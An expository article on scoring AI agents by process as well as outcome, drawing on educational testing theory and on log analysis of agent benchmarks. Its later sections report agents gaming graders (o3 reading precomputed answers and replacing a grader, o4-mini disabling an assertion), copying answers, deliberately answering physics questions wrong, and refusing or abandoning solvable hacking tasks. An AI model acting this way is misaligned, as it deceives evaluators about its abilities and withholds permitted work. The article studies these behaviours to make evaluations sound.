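# Scoring process as well as outcome when evaluating AI model capabilities

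## Outcomes, processes and what a test score claims

Evaluators of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate what a model can do by giving it tasks and scoring the results. Most report an outcome score, which depends only on the final answer or the final state of the task environment, such as the number at the end of a mathematics problem or whether a program passes its tests. A process score depends on how the model reached that result, such as the reasoning it wrote, the actions it took, or the time and effort it spent. Educational testing has dealt with both for decades, and most of the vocabulary for comparing them comes from that field.

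Suppose an evaluator asks an AI system to fix a bug in a program and counts the task as solved if twelve automatic tests pass. In one run, the system reproduces the failure, traces it to a function that miscounts leap years, and rewrites the function. In another run, it finds a corrected copy of the program that the task's author forgot to delete from the working folder, and copies it over the faulty one. All twelve tests pass both times, so both runs score 1.

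Both scores are correct, since the tests did pass, but an evaluator who sees only the scores cannot tell which run involved any debugging and has little basis for guessing how the system would do on a program with no leftover copy beside it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that a successful fix may reflect understanding or a patch copied from the project's version history, and that a low score may reflect a lack of ability or a bottleneck in the software around the model. The example here is invented, but *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists eight real cases in which agents found a benchmark's answers online.

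### The parts of an evaluation

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, which educational testers call items, with a rule for scoring them. Evaluators use benchmarks to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and split each into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, for instance, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. Exact matching was by far the most common metric, used at least in part by 81.3% of the benchmarks and alone by 40.7%. A benchmark that only matches final answers does not score anything the model did before giving them. Of the 445 benchmarks, 17.1% used a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answer, reasoning or actions.

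An agent is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps with little human input. It consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and prompts. An agent's score therefore reflects the model and scaffold together, and changing either can change the score. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, calls the scaffold a harness, but Kirgis and colleagues use "evaluation harness" to mean the infrastructure that hosts a run and handles the grading.

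Process data are the record of what a model or a human test taker did between receiving a task and finishing it. With AI models they come in three kinds:

- A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer.
- A trajectory is the full sequence of reasoning, actions and observations in one run. It includes each tool the agent called, such as a web search or a file editor, and what came back.
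- Records of time and effort cover the minutes a run took, the number of steps, the money spent, or the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

In the debugging example, the trajectory would be conclusive, because it would contain the command that copied the file. The trace might or might not mention the copying. Timing would probably show that the second run was shorter, but a system that spotted the leap-year mistake at once could be just as fast.

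### What a score claims

A construct is the ability that a test is designed to measure, such as debugging skill, reading comprehension or mathematical reasoning. Nobody observes a construct directly, so a claim about it always goes beyond the score. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) criticises researchers for often reporting benchmark results as if they were the capability itself.

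The standard reference on how to justify an interpretation of a test score is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. The 2014 edition defines validity as how far evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. Validity is thus a property of an interpretation, and the *Standards* explicitly reject the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test".

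The score from the run that copied the file supports the interpretation "This agent, in this folder, can get the tests to pass", but not "This agent can repair unfamiliar code". Kirgis and colleagues describe a subtler case, a benchmark that cuts agents off after a fixed number of tokens. If the evaluator wants to know about an agent's general capacity for cyberattacks, the cut-off spoils the measurement. If the claim concerns only that model with that scaffold and token budget, the measurement is fine, though whether the result carries over to other settings remains an open question.

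An interpretation can fail because the test measures something extra. Score differences that come from anything other than the construct are called construct-irrelevant variance. A mathematics test with long-winded questions partly measures reading, so weak readers lose marks. Among the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 21.1% required answers in a structured format, which can itself be hard for a model. The leftover file also introduces construct-irrelevant variance, but it raises scores rather than lowering them, because any agent that happens to look through the folder benefits.

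A test can also measure too little of the construct, which testers call construct underrepresentation. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. The question writers chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so success on these problems would not predict success with larger numbers. An outcome score can have this fault even when the model reaches every answer honestly. If the construct includes working methodically or checking one's own work, a score based only on the answer leaves part of it out.

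Reliability is a separate property, the consistency of a score across repeated measurements. An agent that solves a task in three runs out of ten gives an unreliable result on any single run. But a highly reliable score can still be misinterpreted, as when an agent scores 1 every time because it finds the leftover file every time.

### Five sources of evidence

AERA, APA and NCME identify five sources of evidence for an interpretation of a test score. They treat these as contributing to a single judgement of validity rather than as five kinds of validity.

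- Test content: whether the items cover the construct and stay within it. Experts usually judge this by comparing the items with a written specification.
- Response processes: whether test takers actually do, while answering, what the interpretation assumes they do.
- Internal structure: whether the items relate to one another as the construct implies. If a test supposedly measures one ability, for example, its items should hang together.
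- Relations to other variables: whether scores agree with other measures of the same construct, agree less with measures of different ones, and predict what they should.
- Consequences of testing: whether using the scores brings the intended benefits, and whether any harm traces back to a flaw in the test.

AI benchmarks look weak on the fourth source. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that model rankings correlated as strongly between benchmarks with different labels, such as knowledge and reasoning, as between benchmarks with the same label. The labels may not correspond to separate abilities.

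Process data bear mainly on the second source. AERA, APA and NCME give the example of a test of mathematical reasoning, where it matters whether people reason about the problem or apply a memorised procedure that happens to fit those items. To find out, a tester can ask people how they solved an item, keep their successive drafts, or record their eye movements and response times. The same source of evidence covers graders. If judges are supposed to mark an essay's content, someone should check that handwriting does not sway them, and this requirement extends naturally to judge models.

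Evidence about the process is necessary when a claim is about the process, or when a test-taker could get the right answer without the ability being tested. Agents with access to files and the internet often can. Ercikan and Pellegrino, in *Validation of Score Meaning for the Next Generation of Assessments*, complain that testers rarely use this kind of evidence, and argue that other sources of evidence have questionable value without it. Their argument seems too strong as a general rule. AERA, APA and NCME point out that some constructs concern only whether the problem was solved, and that several routes to the answer may be equally good. In a 2016 pilot of a writing test for American eighth-graders, for example, four students typed, paused and deleted in markedly different patterns, and all four received full marks.

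### The two-parameter model

Testers seldom stop at counting correct answers. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate people's ability and the items' difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the two-parameter model, the probability that test taker $i$ answers item $j$ correctly is

$$P(X_{ij}=1 \mid \theta_i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

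Here $\theta_i$ is the test taker's ability, usually on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The difficulty $b_j$ is the ability at which the chance of success is one half. The discrimination $a_j$ determines how sharply that chance rises as ability increases past $b_j$.

Suppose a model with ability $\theta = 1$ is given an item with difficulty $b = 0.5$ and discrimination $a = 1.5$. The exponent is $-1.5 \times (1 - 0.5) = -0.75$, and $e^{-0.75}$ is about 0.47, so the probability of a correct answer is $1/1.47$, or about 0.68. A weaker model with $\theta = 0$ has a probability of about 0.32 on the same item. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the two probabilities would be about 0.56 and 0.44, and the item would distinguish the models much less well.

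Once the item parameters are known, the ability estimate depends on the answers only through the sum of the discriminations of the items answered correctly. An item with $a = 1.5$ counts as much as three items with $a = 0.5$. A copied answer therefore distorts the estimate most on the items that testers value most, and the formula can't detect the copying because $X_{ij}$ is 1 however the model got the answer. If nearly every model finds the leftover file, the item will look easy and lose influence. If only a few find it, the item will look hard and those few will look able. Extended statistical models add response times or actions to the estimate, but the basic one uses only whether each answer is right or wrong.

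### From by-product to design

Large educational surveys began collecting process data more or less by accident. When they moved from paper to computers, the testing software began to log clicks, keystrokes and times, though nobody had designed these logs for studying students' thinking. Surveys first used the logs mostly for routine tasks. For example, in PIAAC, the survey of adult skills run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), automatic scoring treated an item as "not administered" if the participant spent less than five seconds on it.

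Early scores in PISA, the OECD's survey of 15-year-olds, left much of the recorded data unused. *Process Data*, by Zhang, He and Kwon, describes a 2012 item called Climate Control, in which students move three sliders to find out which of them affect temperature and humidity. The log recorded every slider setting a student tried, but the score came from a matching question at the end. One student tried moving only the top slider at 25.1 seconds, reset at 42.5, tried moving all three at 56.9, and finished the item at 62.2 with a correct answer. Moving one slider at a time isolates its effect and moving all three together does not, but the final score doesn't reflect which the student did.

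The OECD's *The uses of process data in large-scale educational assessments* later summed up the change as a move from process data as a "by-product" to their use "by design". The planned PISA 2025 test Learning in the Digital World takes the second approach. The OECD's *The Uses of Process Data in PISA* (2023) explains that the test's designers first state what they want to claim about students, then decide what behaviour would support the claim, and only then build a task that elicits it. In one prototype, students investigate what determines how people rate a film. The scoring rule for controlled experimentation uses the student's sequence of actions, and a student earns the point by running three trials that vary the ticket price while holding the distance to the cinema constant.

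A process score also has construct-irrelevant variance, meaning that it partly reflects things other than the skill being tested. OECD staff note that a student might run no proper experiment simply because the drop-down menus were confusing. They also acknowledge that PISA still relied almost exclusively on correct responses to measure performance, even though its frameworks increasingly stressed reasoning and problem solving.

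### What counts as a response process

Researchers have not agreed on what a response process is. In *Process and Product in Computer-Based Assessments*, Zumbo, Maddox and Care argue that researchers tend to define it by whatever data they happen to collect. Those with log files think of keystrokes and response times, those who run interviews think of what people say aloud, and psychologists lean towards physiological data.

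The written definitions also differ. Ercikan and Pellegrino include thought processes, strategies, approaches and behaviours, some of which can be observed and some only inferred. Anita Hubley and Bruno Zumbo define response processes as the mechanisms that underlie what people do, think or feel when they respond, including emotion and motivation. A click is therefore part of the process under the first definition, but only evidence of it under the second.

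Zumbo and colleagues favour distinguishing response processes from process data. They note that process data may support a claim about the construct the test is meant to measure, such as problem solving, or about something else, such as effort or engagement. Each claim needs its own validation, however precise the data are. A log can time a click to the millisecond yet contain no record of the previous minute, which the student spent working on scratch paper. Their main example is response time. People with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder respond at speeds that fluctuate from moment to moment regardless of how well they have mastered a skill, and people with dyslexia tend to read more slowly. Treating very fast answers as guesses can misjudge such test takers.

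They want the *Standards* updated to reflect how widely testers now use process data. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced the committee now revising them.

The disagreement matters for AI because a reasoning trace has a different status under each definition. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which applies the five sources to language models, uses the definition based on mechanisms. Under it, evidence about response processes has to show that whatever generates the outputs matches what the interpretation presupposes. A tool call in a trajectory records what the agent did, but a reasoning trace is more text from the same model, and treating it as an account of how the model reached its answer requires further evidence.

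## Deciding what the process score is for

How much evidence a process score needs depends on its purpose. Evaluators use process scores to check that an outcome score measures what it appears to measure, to estimate an ability more precisely, to measure an ability whose definition includes the process, or to report a separate result alongside the outcome. The same run can count for the model, against it, or not at all, depending on the purpose.

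### One bug fix, four uses

Suppose the agent from the debugging example gets the same faulty program in a folder with no corrected copy. It takes 90 steps. It spends the first 40 on a file unrelated to dates, then reproduces the failure, tries two repairs that don't work and finds one that does. It runs the twelve tests after every edit. A second agent repairs the function in 15 steps and runs the tests once, at the end, but both agents get an outcome score of 1.

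An evaluator who only wants to check the outcome score reads the 90 steps for anything that would make "repaired the program" false, such as a copied patch or a change to the tests. This run contains nothing like that, so the score stands regardless of the run's length. Educational testers make similar checks. *Evaluating Neural Networks Architectures for Competency Prediction from Process Data* mentions research that used process data to identify cheating, disengagement and prior knowledge of the questions.

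Evaluators need evidence that the check catches what it should, and Kirgis and colleagues say how strong that evidence must be depends on the goal. A few confirmed incidents are enough to establish that a coding agent sometimes deletes databases, and the main concern is missing some. To estimate how a behaviour affects success rates, the evaluator also has to keep false alarms down, because both missed cases and false alarms can bias the result.

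A process score can make an estimate of ability more precise. Two agents that each fix 30 of 50 bugs may get similar estimates with wide margins of error, and step counts can narrow the margins if they are related to ability. The estimate is still of the ability to fix bugs, so the 90 steps matter only as far as step counts predict success on other bugs. If abler agents usually finish sooner, the 90-step run lowers the estimate a little. On hard tasks the relation may reverse. Goldhammer, Hahnel and colleagues (2021), in *From byproduct to design factor*, expect people who spend more time on the relevant information to succeed more often. They also note that this way of gaining precision uses only an empirical relation, so the evaluator needs no theory of what the extra steps meant. But the relation has to hold for new bugs and new agents, and the revised estimate should predict bug-fixing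 better than the old one did. If it predicts something else better, the evaluator has changed the construct being measured without saying so.

Evaluators can legitimately change the construct if they do so openly. For example, the construct of the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 includes efficiency. If good debugging also includes efficiency, the first agent's 90 steps count against it, but if good debugging includes checking one's own work, the same run counts in the agent's favour because it tested every edit. The data can't settle which definition to use, so the evaluator has to argue from the test's purpose that the process belongs in the construct, and then show that the score measures it.

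*Using process features to investigate scientific problem-solving in large-scale assessments* recommends defining process features, showing that they correlate with performance, and only then building them into scoring rules. That order works when process features are used to make an estimate more precise, but it seems too strict when the process is part of what the evaluation is meant to measure. On easy bugs, where nearly every first repair works, agents that check their work may succeed no more often than agents that don't, but checking would still be part of what the evaluation is meant to measure. And a feature that correlated perfectly with the outcome would add no information to it.

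The last option is to leave the outcome score alone and report the process beside it. For example, a report could list twelve of twelve tests passed, 90 steps taken, and every edit tested. A customer who pays by the step can then consider the number of steps, and one who cares only about the repair can ignore it. Kirgis and colleagues similarly plotted customer-service agents' resistance to persuasion against their success rates. Separate reporting also suits conduct that is bad whatever the result. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent that fails through a small syntax error poses a very different risk from one that fails by deleting a whole branch of a project, though both get the same score. Each extra figure needs its own evidence that it measures what it is meant to measure.

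Evaluators should decide what the process score is for before reading the logs. An evaluator who decides afterward could justify raising the first agent's score, lowering it or leaving it alone.

OECD staff describe a related scale by Bergner and von Davier, which ranks how central the process is to a test's claims:

1. The process is ignorable. If the test asks whether students can add two numbers, the answer is enough.
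2. The process is auxiliary, as when the time spent on an item indicates how engaged the student was.
3. The score for an item takes the process into account. In a virtual laboratory, a student who experiments methodically can earn more than one who reaches the solution by haphazard trial and error.
4. The process is the outcome, and an expert rubric scores it. Self-regulated learning is an example, since it consists of planning, monitoring and evaluating one's own study.
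5. The process is the outcome, and a statistical model scores it while allowing for the way each action depends on earlier ones.

PISA has mostly used process data in an auxiliary role. The OECD attributes this to the success of simpler testing models, which leave out the process and require independent observations. The steps of an agent's run depend on one another, so evaluators who want to score them as a sequence can't use those models as they are.

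### Writing out the argument

The measurement theorist Michael Kane developed the interpretation/use argument to make such choices explicit. It sets out the inferences and assumptions that lead from a test performance to a conclusion, and from there to any decision. In a chapter of Ercikan and Pellegrino's book, Kane and Robert Mislevy describe how to validate one. The tester states the interpretation, reviews the available evidence to find the most questionable assumptions, and concentrates on testing them. An interpretation that survives all reasonable challenges is acceptable until new evidence casts doubt on it.

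Suppose a company wants to use the claim "This model checks its own repairs" to decide how closely people should review the model's changes. The evidence is how often the model ran the tests after an edit in 40 bug-fixing tasks. The claim depends on all five kinds of inference that Goldhammer and colleagues name, following Kane.

| Inference | Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from the log to a number | The rule recognises every test run that follows an edit | The model runs the tests through a script that the rule overlooks |
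| Generalisation: from these 40 bugs to similar ones | The 40 bugs are a fair sample | Nearly all come from one project with very fast tests |
| Explanation: from the number to a habit of checking | Differences between models come from the habit | One model's scaffold runs the tests automatically after each edit |
| Extrapolation: from the benchmark to the company's code | The model behaves the same way there | The company's tests take an hour, and the model skips them |
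| Decision: from the habit to lighter review | Changes that the model has checked need less review | The tests miss the faults that human reviewers catch |

The explanation step looks like the weakest, and it is easy to test by running every model in the same scaffold with automatic testing switched off. If the claim were about the agent, meaning the model and scaffold together, automatic testing would be a good reason for a high score, and this challenge would no longer apply.

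Kane and Mislevy distinguish two ways to interpret test scores. A process-model interpretation rests on an explicit model of how people do the task, and it usually covers a narrow range of tasks because detailed models are laborious to build. One of their examples is a program for teaching the programming language LISP. The program represented competence as 325 rules and used some 500 faulty rules to interpret students' errors. A trait interpretation concerns a broad ability, such as reading or debugging, for which nobody has a single model.

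Process evidence matters for traits too, though less directly. The tester has to show that the tasks require the ability and that unrelated skills don't unduly affect performance. Kane and Mislevy describe a study by Carpenter, Just and Shell of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test that uses visual pattern puzzles. The researchers wrote a program that solved about as many puzzles as high-scoring college students. Its success rates across items correlated at 0.9 with the students'. A version with fewer rules and less capacity for nested goals missed more puzzles, mostly ones that weaker students tended to miss. The researchers concluded that the test mainly measures working memory, a more specific interpretation than the scores alone could have supported.

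Kane and Mislevy also warn that scores may not support the same interpretation for groups that solve the tasks by different processes. This applies to comparisons between AI models too. If one model fixes 60% of bugs by diagnosing them and another fixes 60% by recalling published patches, their equal scores are a poor guide to how each will do on new code.

### From a log event to evidence

The scoring and explanation steps take more work than they appear to, because a log contains only events and times. Goldhammer and colleagues break that work down using an item from PIAAC, the survey of adult skills. The item shows a page of search results and asks people to bookmark every job site that requires neither a fee nor registration. In their example, two log events record that a test taker opened a relevant site at 164,959 milliseconds and returned to the results at 166,984.

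They first translate the events into low-level features, which are either momentary actions, such as opening the site, or states with a duration, such as viewing the site for 2,025 milliseconds. A rule then combines the features into a process indicator, in this case the total time on relevant pages. Finally, they interpret the indicator as evidence about a construct, the allocation of cognitive resources. This interpretation can still be wrong, since a test taker who daydreams on the right page gets credit for the time. *Sociocognitive and Argumentation Perspectives on Psychometric Modeling in Educational Assessment* gives the general reason for using intermediate layers, which is that modelling directly from clicks to constructs usually works badly.

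In the bug fix, the raw event might be that the agent ran the test command. The agent could run it before any edit to reproduce the failure, or after an edit to check the repair. Goldhammer and colleagues insist on interpreting events in context because the same event can represent different actions depending on what came before it. The indicator could be the share of edits that the agent tested before moving on.

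The design of the task limits what anyone can infer from the log. If the job-search item had required people to choose from the snippets on the results page, researchers would have needed eye-tracking to measure how long people spent on each snippet, because the log would not have recorded it. Similarly, if an agent prints the whole program with one command, researchers can't tell from the log which function it examined.

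*What to make of and how to interpret process data* (Goldhammer and Zehner, 2017) suggests challenging an indicator by deriving predictions from it. If very fast answers come from people who aren't trying, those answers should be right about as often as guesses, and a high-stakes test should produce fewer of them. For the bug fix, one prediction is that a model that habitually checks its work will test its edits even when the instructions don't mention tests.

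### The objection that only outcomes matter

Some evaluators would consider most of this unnecessary. Kirgis and colleagues summarize this view as "a win is a win". On this view, an agent that succeeds by an unforeseen shortcut has demonstrated a capability, and evaluators should not dictate how it completes the task. Evaluators worried about costly actions or persistent weaknesses can test for those separately.

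Kirgis and colleagues reply that this confuses evaluation with deployment. A benchmark is a sandbox meant to predict how an agent will behave in practice, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed after a small change to the scaffold or the environment. The agent that copied the leftover file did show skill at searching folders, but its score is reported as a debugging score.

An evaluator could answer this without a process score by deleting the file and running the test again, but only if they already know about the file. Kirgis and colleagues argue that designers cannot foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks grow longer. An evaluator learns what to delete by reading the log. They also argue that agents which take dangerous intermediate steps should be treated differently. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the capability score is wrong. Someone who defends outcome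 scoring could agree and report the dangerous steps separately.

Some complaints about outcome scores can be addressed with better outcome scores. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that project maintainers would reject half of the passing solutions on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. If the maintainers object to unreadable code, a reviewer can score readability from the finished code without knowing how the agent wrote it.

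The objection holds when the claim is only about the result, as with adding two numbers. It also holds when the shortcut will also be available in the agent's real work. Programmers search a project's history for earlier fixes, so an agent that does the same at a company where the history is available is doing its job. And when an evaluation tests whether an agent can break into a computer system at all, a route the evaluator didn't anticipate is as alarming as the expected one.

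### Mathematics: when the outcome is a proxy

A computer can check a formal proof completely, regardless of how the model found it, which makes mathematics seem ideal for outcome scoring. But in September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration objecting to AI companies' use of mathematical problems as a benchmark. Tao (2026) published the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields, but call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight.

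They are in effect making a validity argument. They write that solving a famous problem used to be "a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods", which mathematicians then discussed and simplified, ideally until a student could learn them from a textbook. People could infer understanding from a solution because of that human process. When an AI system produces the solution and its owner rushes to announce it without a proper write-up or an account of earlier work, the solution can be just as correct but much weaker evidence of understanding.

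Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) presents two criticisms. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but considers understanding relative, since mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. Nguyen thinks formally verified results add to the mathematical toolkit even if nobody understands them yet. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU in Munich, also agrees about understanding, but argues that universities have long rewarded output by counting papers and citations, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming efficient at what universities reward.

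Neither reply justifies inferring understanding from a solution. Nguyen's gives a reason to value solutions even without that inference, and Doğan's suggests that the inference was already unreliable for human work. A checked proof is enough to support the claim that a model can prove hard theorems. But to claim that the model advances mathematical understanding, an evaluator needs to know whether the proof contains a new method and whether mathematicians can explain it and use it elsewhere. Scoring the model's reasoning trace would not settle that either, because much of the process that Tao and the other signatories value happens among people after the model has finished.

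## Reading the logs to check an outcome score

An evaluator checks an outcome score by searching the logs for successes that the agent didn't earn and failures that weren't its fault. Kirgis and colleagues call this log analysis and give four principles for it. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed procedure in much the same order and illustrates it with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden string called a flag. The researchers wanted to know whether to believe the models' scores, which were lower than they had expected.

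### The procedure

The evaluator first chooses which inference to test, such as the inference from a low Cybench score to weak hacking ability. A different inference may need different evidence from the same logs. When Kirgis and colleagues compared customer-service agents' success rates with their resistance to persuasion, they used only the tasks in which a simulated customer presses for something the rules forbid. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had roughly equal scores.

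The log has to contain everything the question depends on, including the agent's instructions and tools, each action and its result, and the grader's inputs and decision. Instructions are easy to leave out because they come from several places. In AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, the benchmark's instructions were to return a blank answer if the agent could not find the information, but the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer anyway and mark it "false". *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* explains that the grader then sometimes treated an agent's explanation for abstaining as its answer, an error that someone who saw only the benchmark's instructions would blame on the agent.

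Next, the evaluator reads sample transcripts and writes a rubric, a set of rules for deciding whether a run contains the behaviour in question. Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling passes, failures, runs that stopped near a limit, and successes with suspiciously few steps. In the Cybench logs, they found agents refusing to take key steps, calling them "too dangerous". A search for words like "sorry" and "dangerous" missed some clear refusals, so they wrote a rubric for a judge model with four categories: no refusal, partial refusal followed by real progress, indirect avoidance, and persistent refusal.

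People then label a set of runs that were not used to write the rubric, and the evaluator compares their labels with the judge's. Precision is the share of the judge's flags that people confirm, and recall is the share of real cases that the judge finds. One judge model reached an F1 score, which combines the two and has a maximum of 1, of 0.998 at detecting whether a run contained a refusal. While reviewing these results, the researchers noticed agents that gave up and called the puzzle unsolvable. They widened the definition of indirect refusal to include this and compared the judge with the same validation set again. The second comparison was no longer a test on held-out runs, because the validation set had influenced the rubric.

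The last step is to compare how often the behaviour occurs in failed and successful runs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used a judge model to label 1,634 of its 21,730 runs. The labelled runs came from AssistantBench, CORE-Bench (where agents reproduce the results of research papers) and SciCode (where they program scientific algorithms).

| Behaviour | Benchmark | Share of failed runs | Share of successful runs |
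|---|---|---|---|
| Error in using a tool | SciCode | 97.7% | 100% |
| Breach of an instruction | CORE-Bench | 62.8% | 28.1% |
| Barrier in the environment | CORE-Bench | 40.3% | 10.6% |
| Barrier in the environment | AssistantBench | 56.4% | 2.3% |

Almost every SciCode run contained a tool error, so tool errors can't explain why some runs failed and others didn't. On AssistantBench, barriers such as a crashed browser were 24.5 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Most of that ratio probably comes from the rubric, which flagged only runs that ended without a final answer, and those runs can hardly succeed. The CORE-Bench ratio of 3.8 is more informative, though its rubric also required that the problem block progress.

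Even a sound ratio doesn't prove that removing the barrier would have turned a failure into a success. To find out, the researchers would have had to restore each run to the point of failure, correct the fault and let the agent continue, which was beyond their budget.

### Scores that are too high

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, searched its old logs for cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the evaluators implemented it. The definition doesn't require the model to break a stated rule. CAISI's *Background* says that only the evaluator's intent, not the model's, matters for measurement.

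Hamin and Edelman distinguish between solution contamination, where the agent gets information that reveals the answer, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task. In 0.3% of Cybench logs, the agent succeeded by finding the flag or a walkthrough online. On SWE-bench Verified, agents copied from newer versions of the code in 0.1% of logs and gamed the tests in 0.2%. The rate was 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where agents have to exploit a particular software vulnerability. All four figures are lower bounds.

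These averages can hide large differences between models. CAISI ran five models once each on 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found five cases of test gaming, all by OpenAI's o4-mini. That is 0.2% of all the runs but 1% of o4-mini's. In one case, the bug was an assertion (a built-in check) that failed when it shouldn't, and o4-mini disabled the assertion rather than fixing it. On CVE-Bench, the cases clustered by task rather than by model, with several models exploiting the same loopholes. For example, GPT-4o was supposed to send a server a specially crafted request that would put it in an endless loop. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding, and the grader counted this as a success.

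Agents can also find answers in a project's version history. SWE-bench Verified uses bugs that programmers have since fixed, and users of the benchmark found agents reading those fixes in the project's history. CAISI searched for this too and found Claude Opus 4 looking at later changes, but never at the fix for the bug it was working on.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes agents tampering with their scoring. METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI agents work on their own, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring system had already calculated the correct answer for comparison, and o3's program searched the system's memory for that answer and returned it. The program also disabled a function needed to time it properly, so it appeared almost infinitely fast. On another task, o3 replaced the grader with one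 that always reported success.

METR found such behaviour in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 did it at some point in every run. METR suggests that the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring function there, but the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used a different scaffold.

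The evaluator's own software can leak answers too. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used a customer-service benchmark's official scaffold, which gives the model worked examples before it starts. After spending about $1,000 on runs, the researchers learned from the logs that some of the examples came from the test, and they discarded every result from that scaffold.

Attempted cheating is much more common than successful cheating, and only successful cheating raises a score. All the models in CAISI's comparison tried to guess flags on Cybench, but none ever guessed right. Agents also edited the tests on SWE-benchVerified, but the grader restores the originals before scoring. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports eight cases of agents finding a benchmark's answers, and in at least two of them the agent carried on without using the answers.

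### Scores that are too low

Grader faults can make a model seem less capable than it is. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug in HCAST led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. On CORE-Bench, overly strict limits on numerical answers caused Claude Opus 4.5's performance to be underestimated by 17%. OpenAI also stopped using SWE-bench Verified in 2026 because of flawed tests. According to R&D World, OpenAI found such tests in 59.4% of the problems it audited.

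Missing tools have a similar effect. Kirgis and colleagues cite researchers at Transluce, an AI research organisation, who raised performance on a hacking test by 10% just by installing software packages that the scaffold lacked. Some failures are unrelated to the task. If an agent hits a provider's limit on requests and stops without reporting it, the grader records a wrong answer.

Whether a refusal should count as a failure depends on the claim being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a study of 6,390 transcripts from safety tests, in which refusals were one of the main quality problems. A refusal is a real failure if the claim is about what an ordinary user can get the model to do. If the claim is about what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, a refusal is closer to a missing answer, and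 scoring it as zero can make a dangerous model look safe. A model may also fail on purpose. In one case that Kirgis and colleagues cite, o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should answer some incorrectly.

### Half a benchmark removed: tau-Bench Airline

The largest correction that Kirgis and colleagues made themselves was to tau-Bench Airline. In this benchmark, an agent talks with a simulated airline customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and must follow a written policy. They studied 13 models on its 50 tasks.

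The benchmark's usual measure is pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of five attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. With $T$ tasks, $n_i$ attempts at task $i$ and $c_i$ successes, the estimate for $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{n_i}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in nine of ten attempts at a task, 126 of the 252 possible sets of five contain only successes, so the task contributes 0.5. The measure suits customer service, where a company wants the same request handled correctly every time. It is also unusually sensitive to faulty tasks. If a fault spoils half the attempts at random, even a perfect agent passes all five only about 3% of the time.

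The researchers first looked for tasks that agents almost never passed and tasks that more capable models failed more often than less capable ones. They used these tasks to develop a rubric for two judge models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each failed run, the judges assessed whether the agent had complied with the policy and reasonably done what the customer wanted. If it had, they assessed whether a fault in the benchmark best explained the failure. The researchers then checked each task by hand.

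The researchers found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected actions broke the airline's policy, for example by cancelling a booking that didn't qualify for cancellation. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. When they removed all 25, average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Nearly all of that rise comes from the smaller denominator. An average of 20.8% over 50 tasks is equivalent to passing 10.4 tasks consistently, and 40.0% over 25 is equivalent to passing 10.0. The 25 faulty tasks therefore contributed only about 0.4, an average pass rate of 1.6%, as one would expect if they were close to impossible to pass.

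Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the original benchmark showed only about half of the agents' capability. This goes a little beyond the figures because it assumes that agents would do as well on repaired versions of the 25 removed tasks as on the others, which may not be true. Ten of the removed tasks involved cancelling a booking, and if cancellations are especially difficult, removing them also made the test easier. The rubric also covered only failed runs. It would have missed tasks that pass agents for wrong actions, so the correction was much more likely to raise scores than to lower them.

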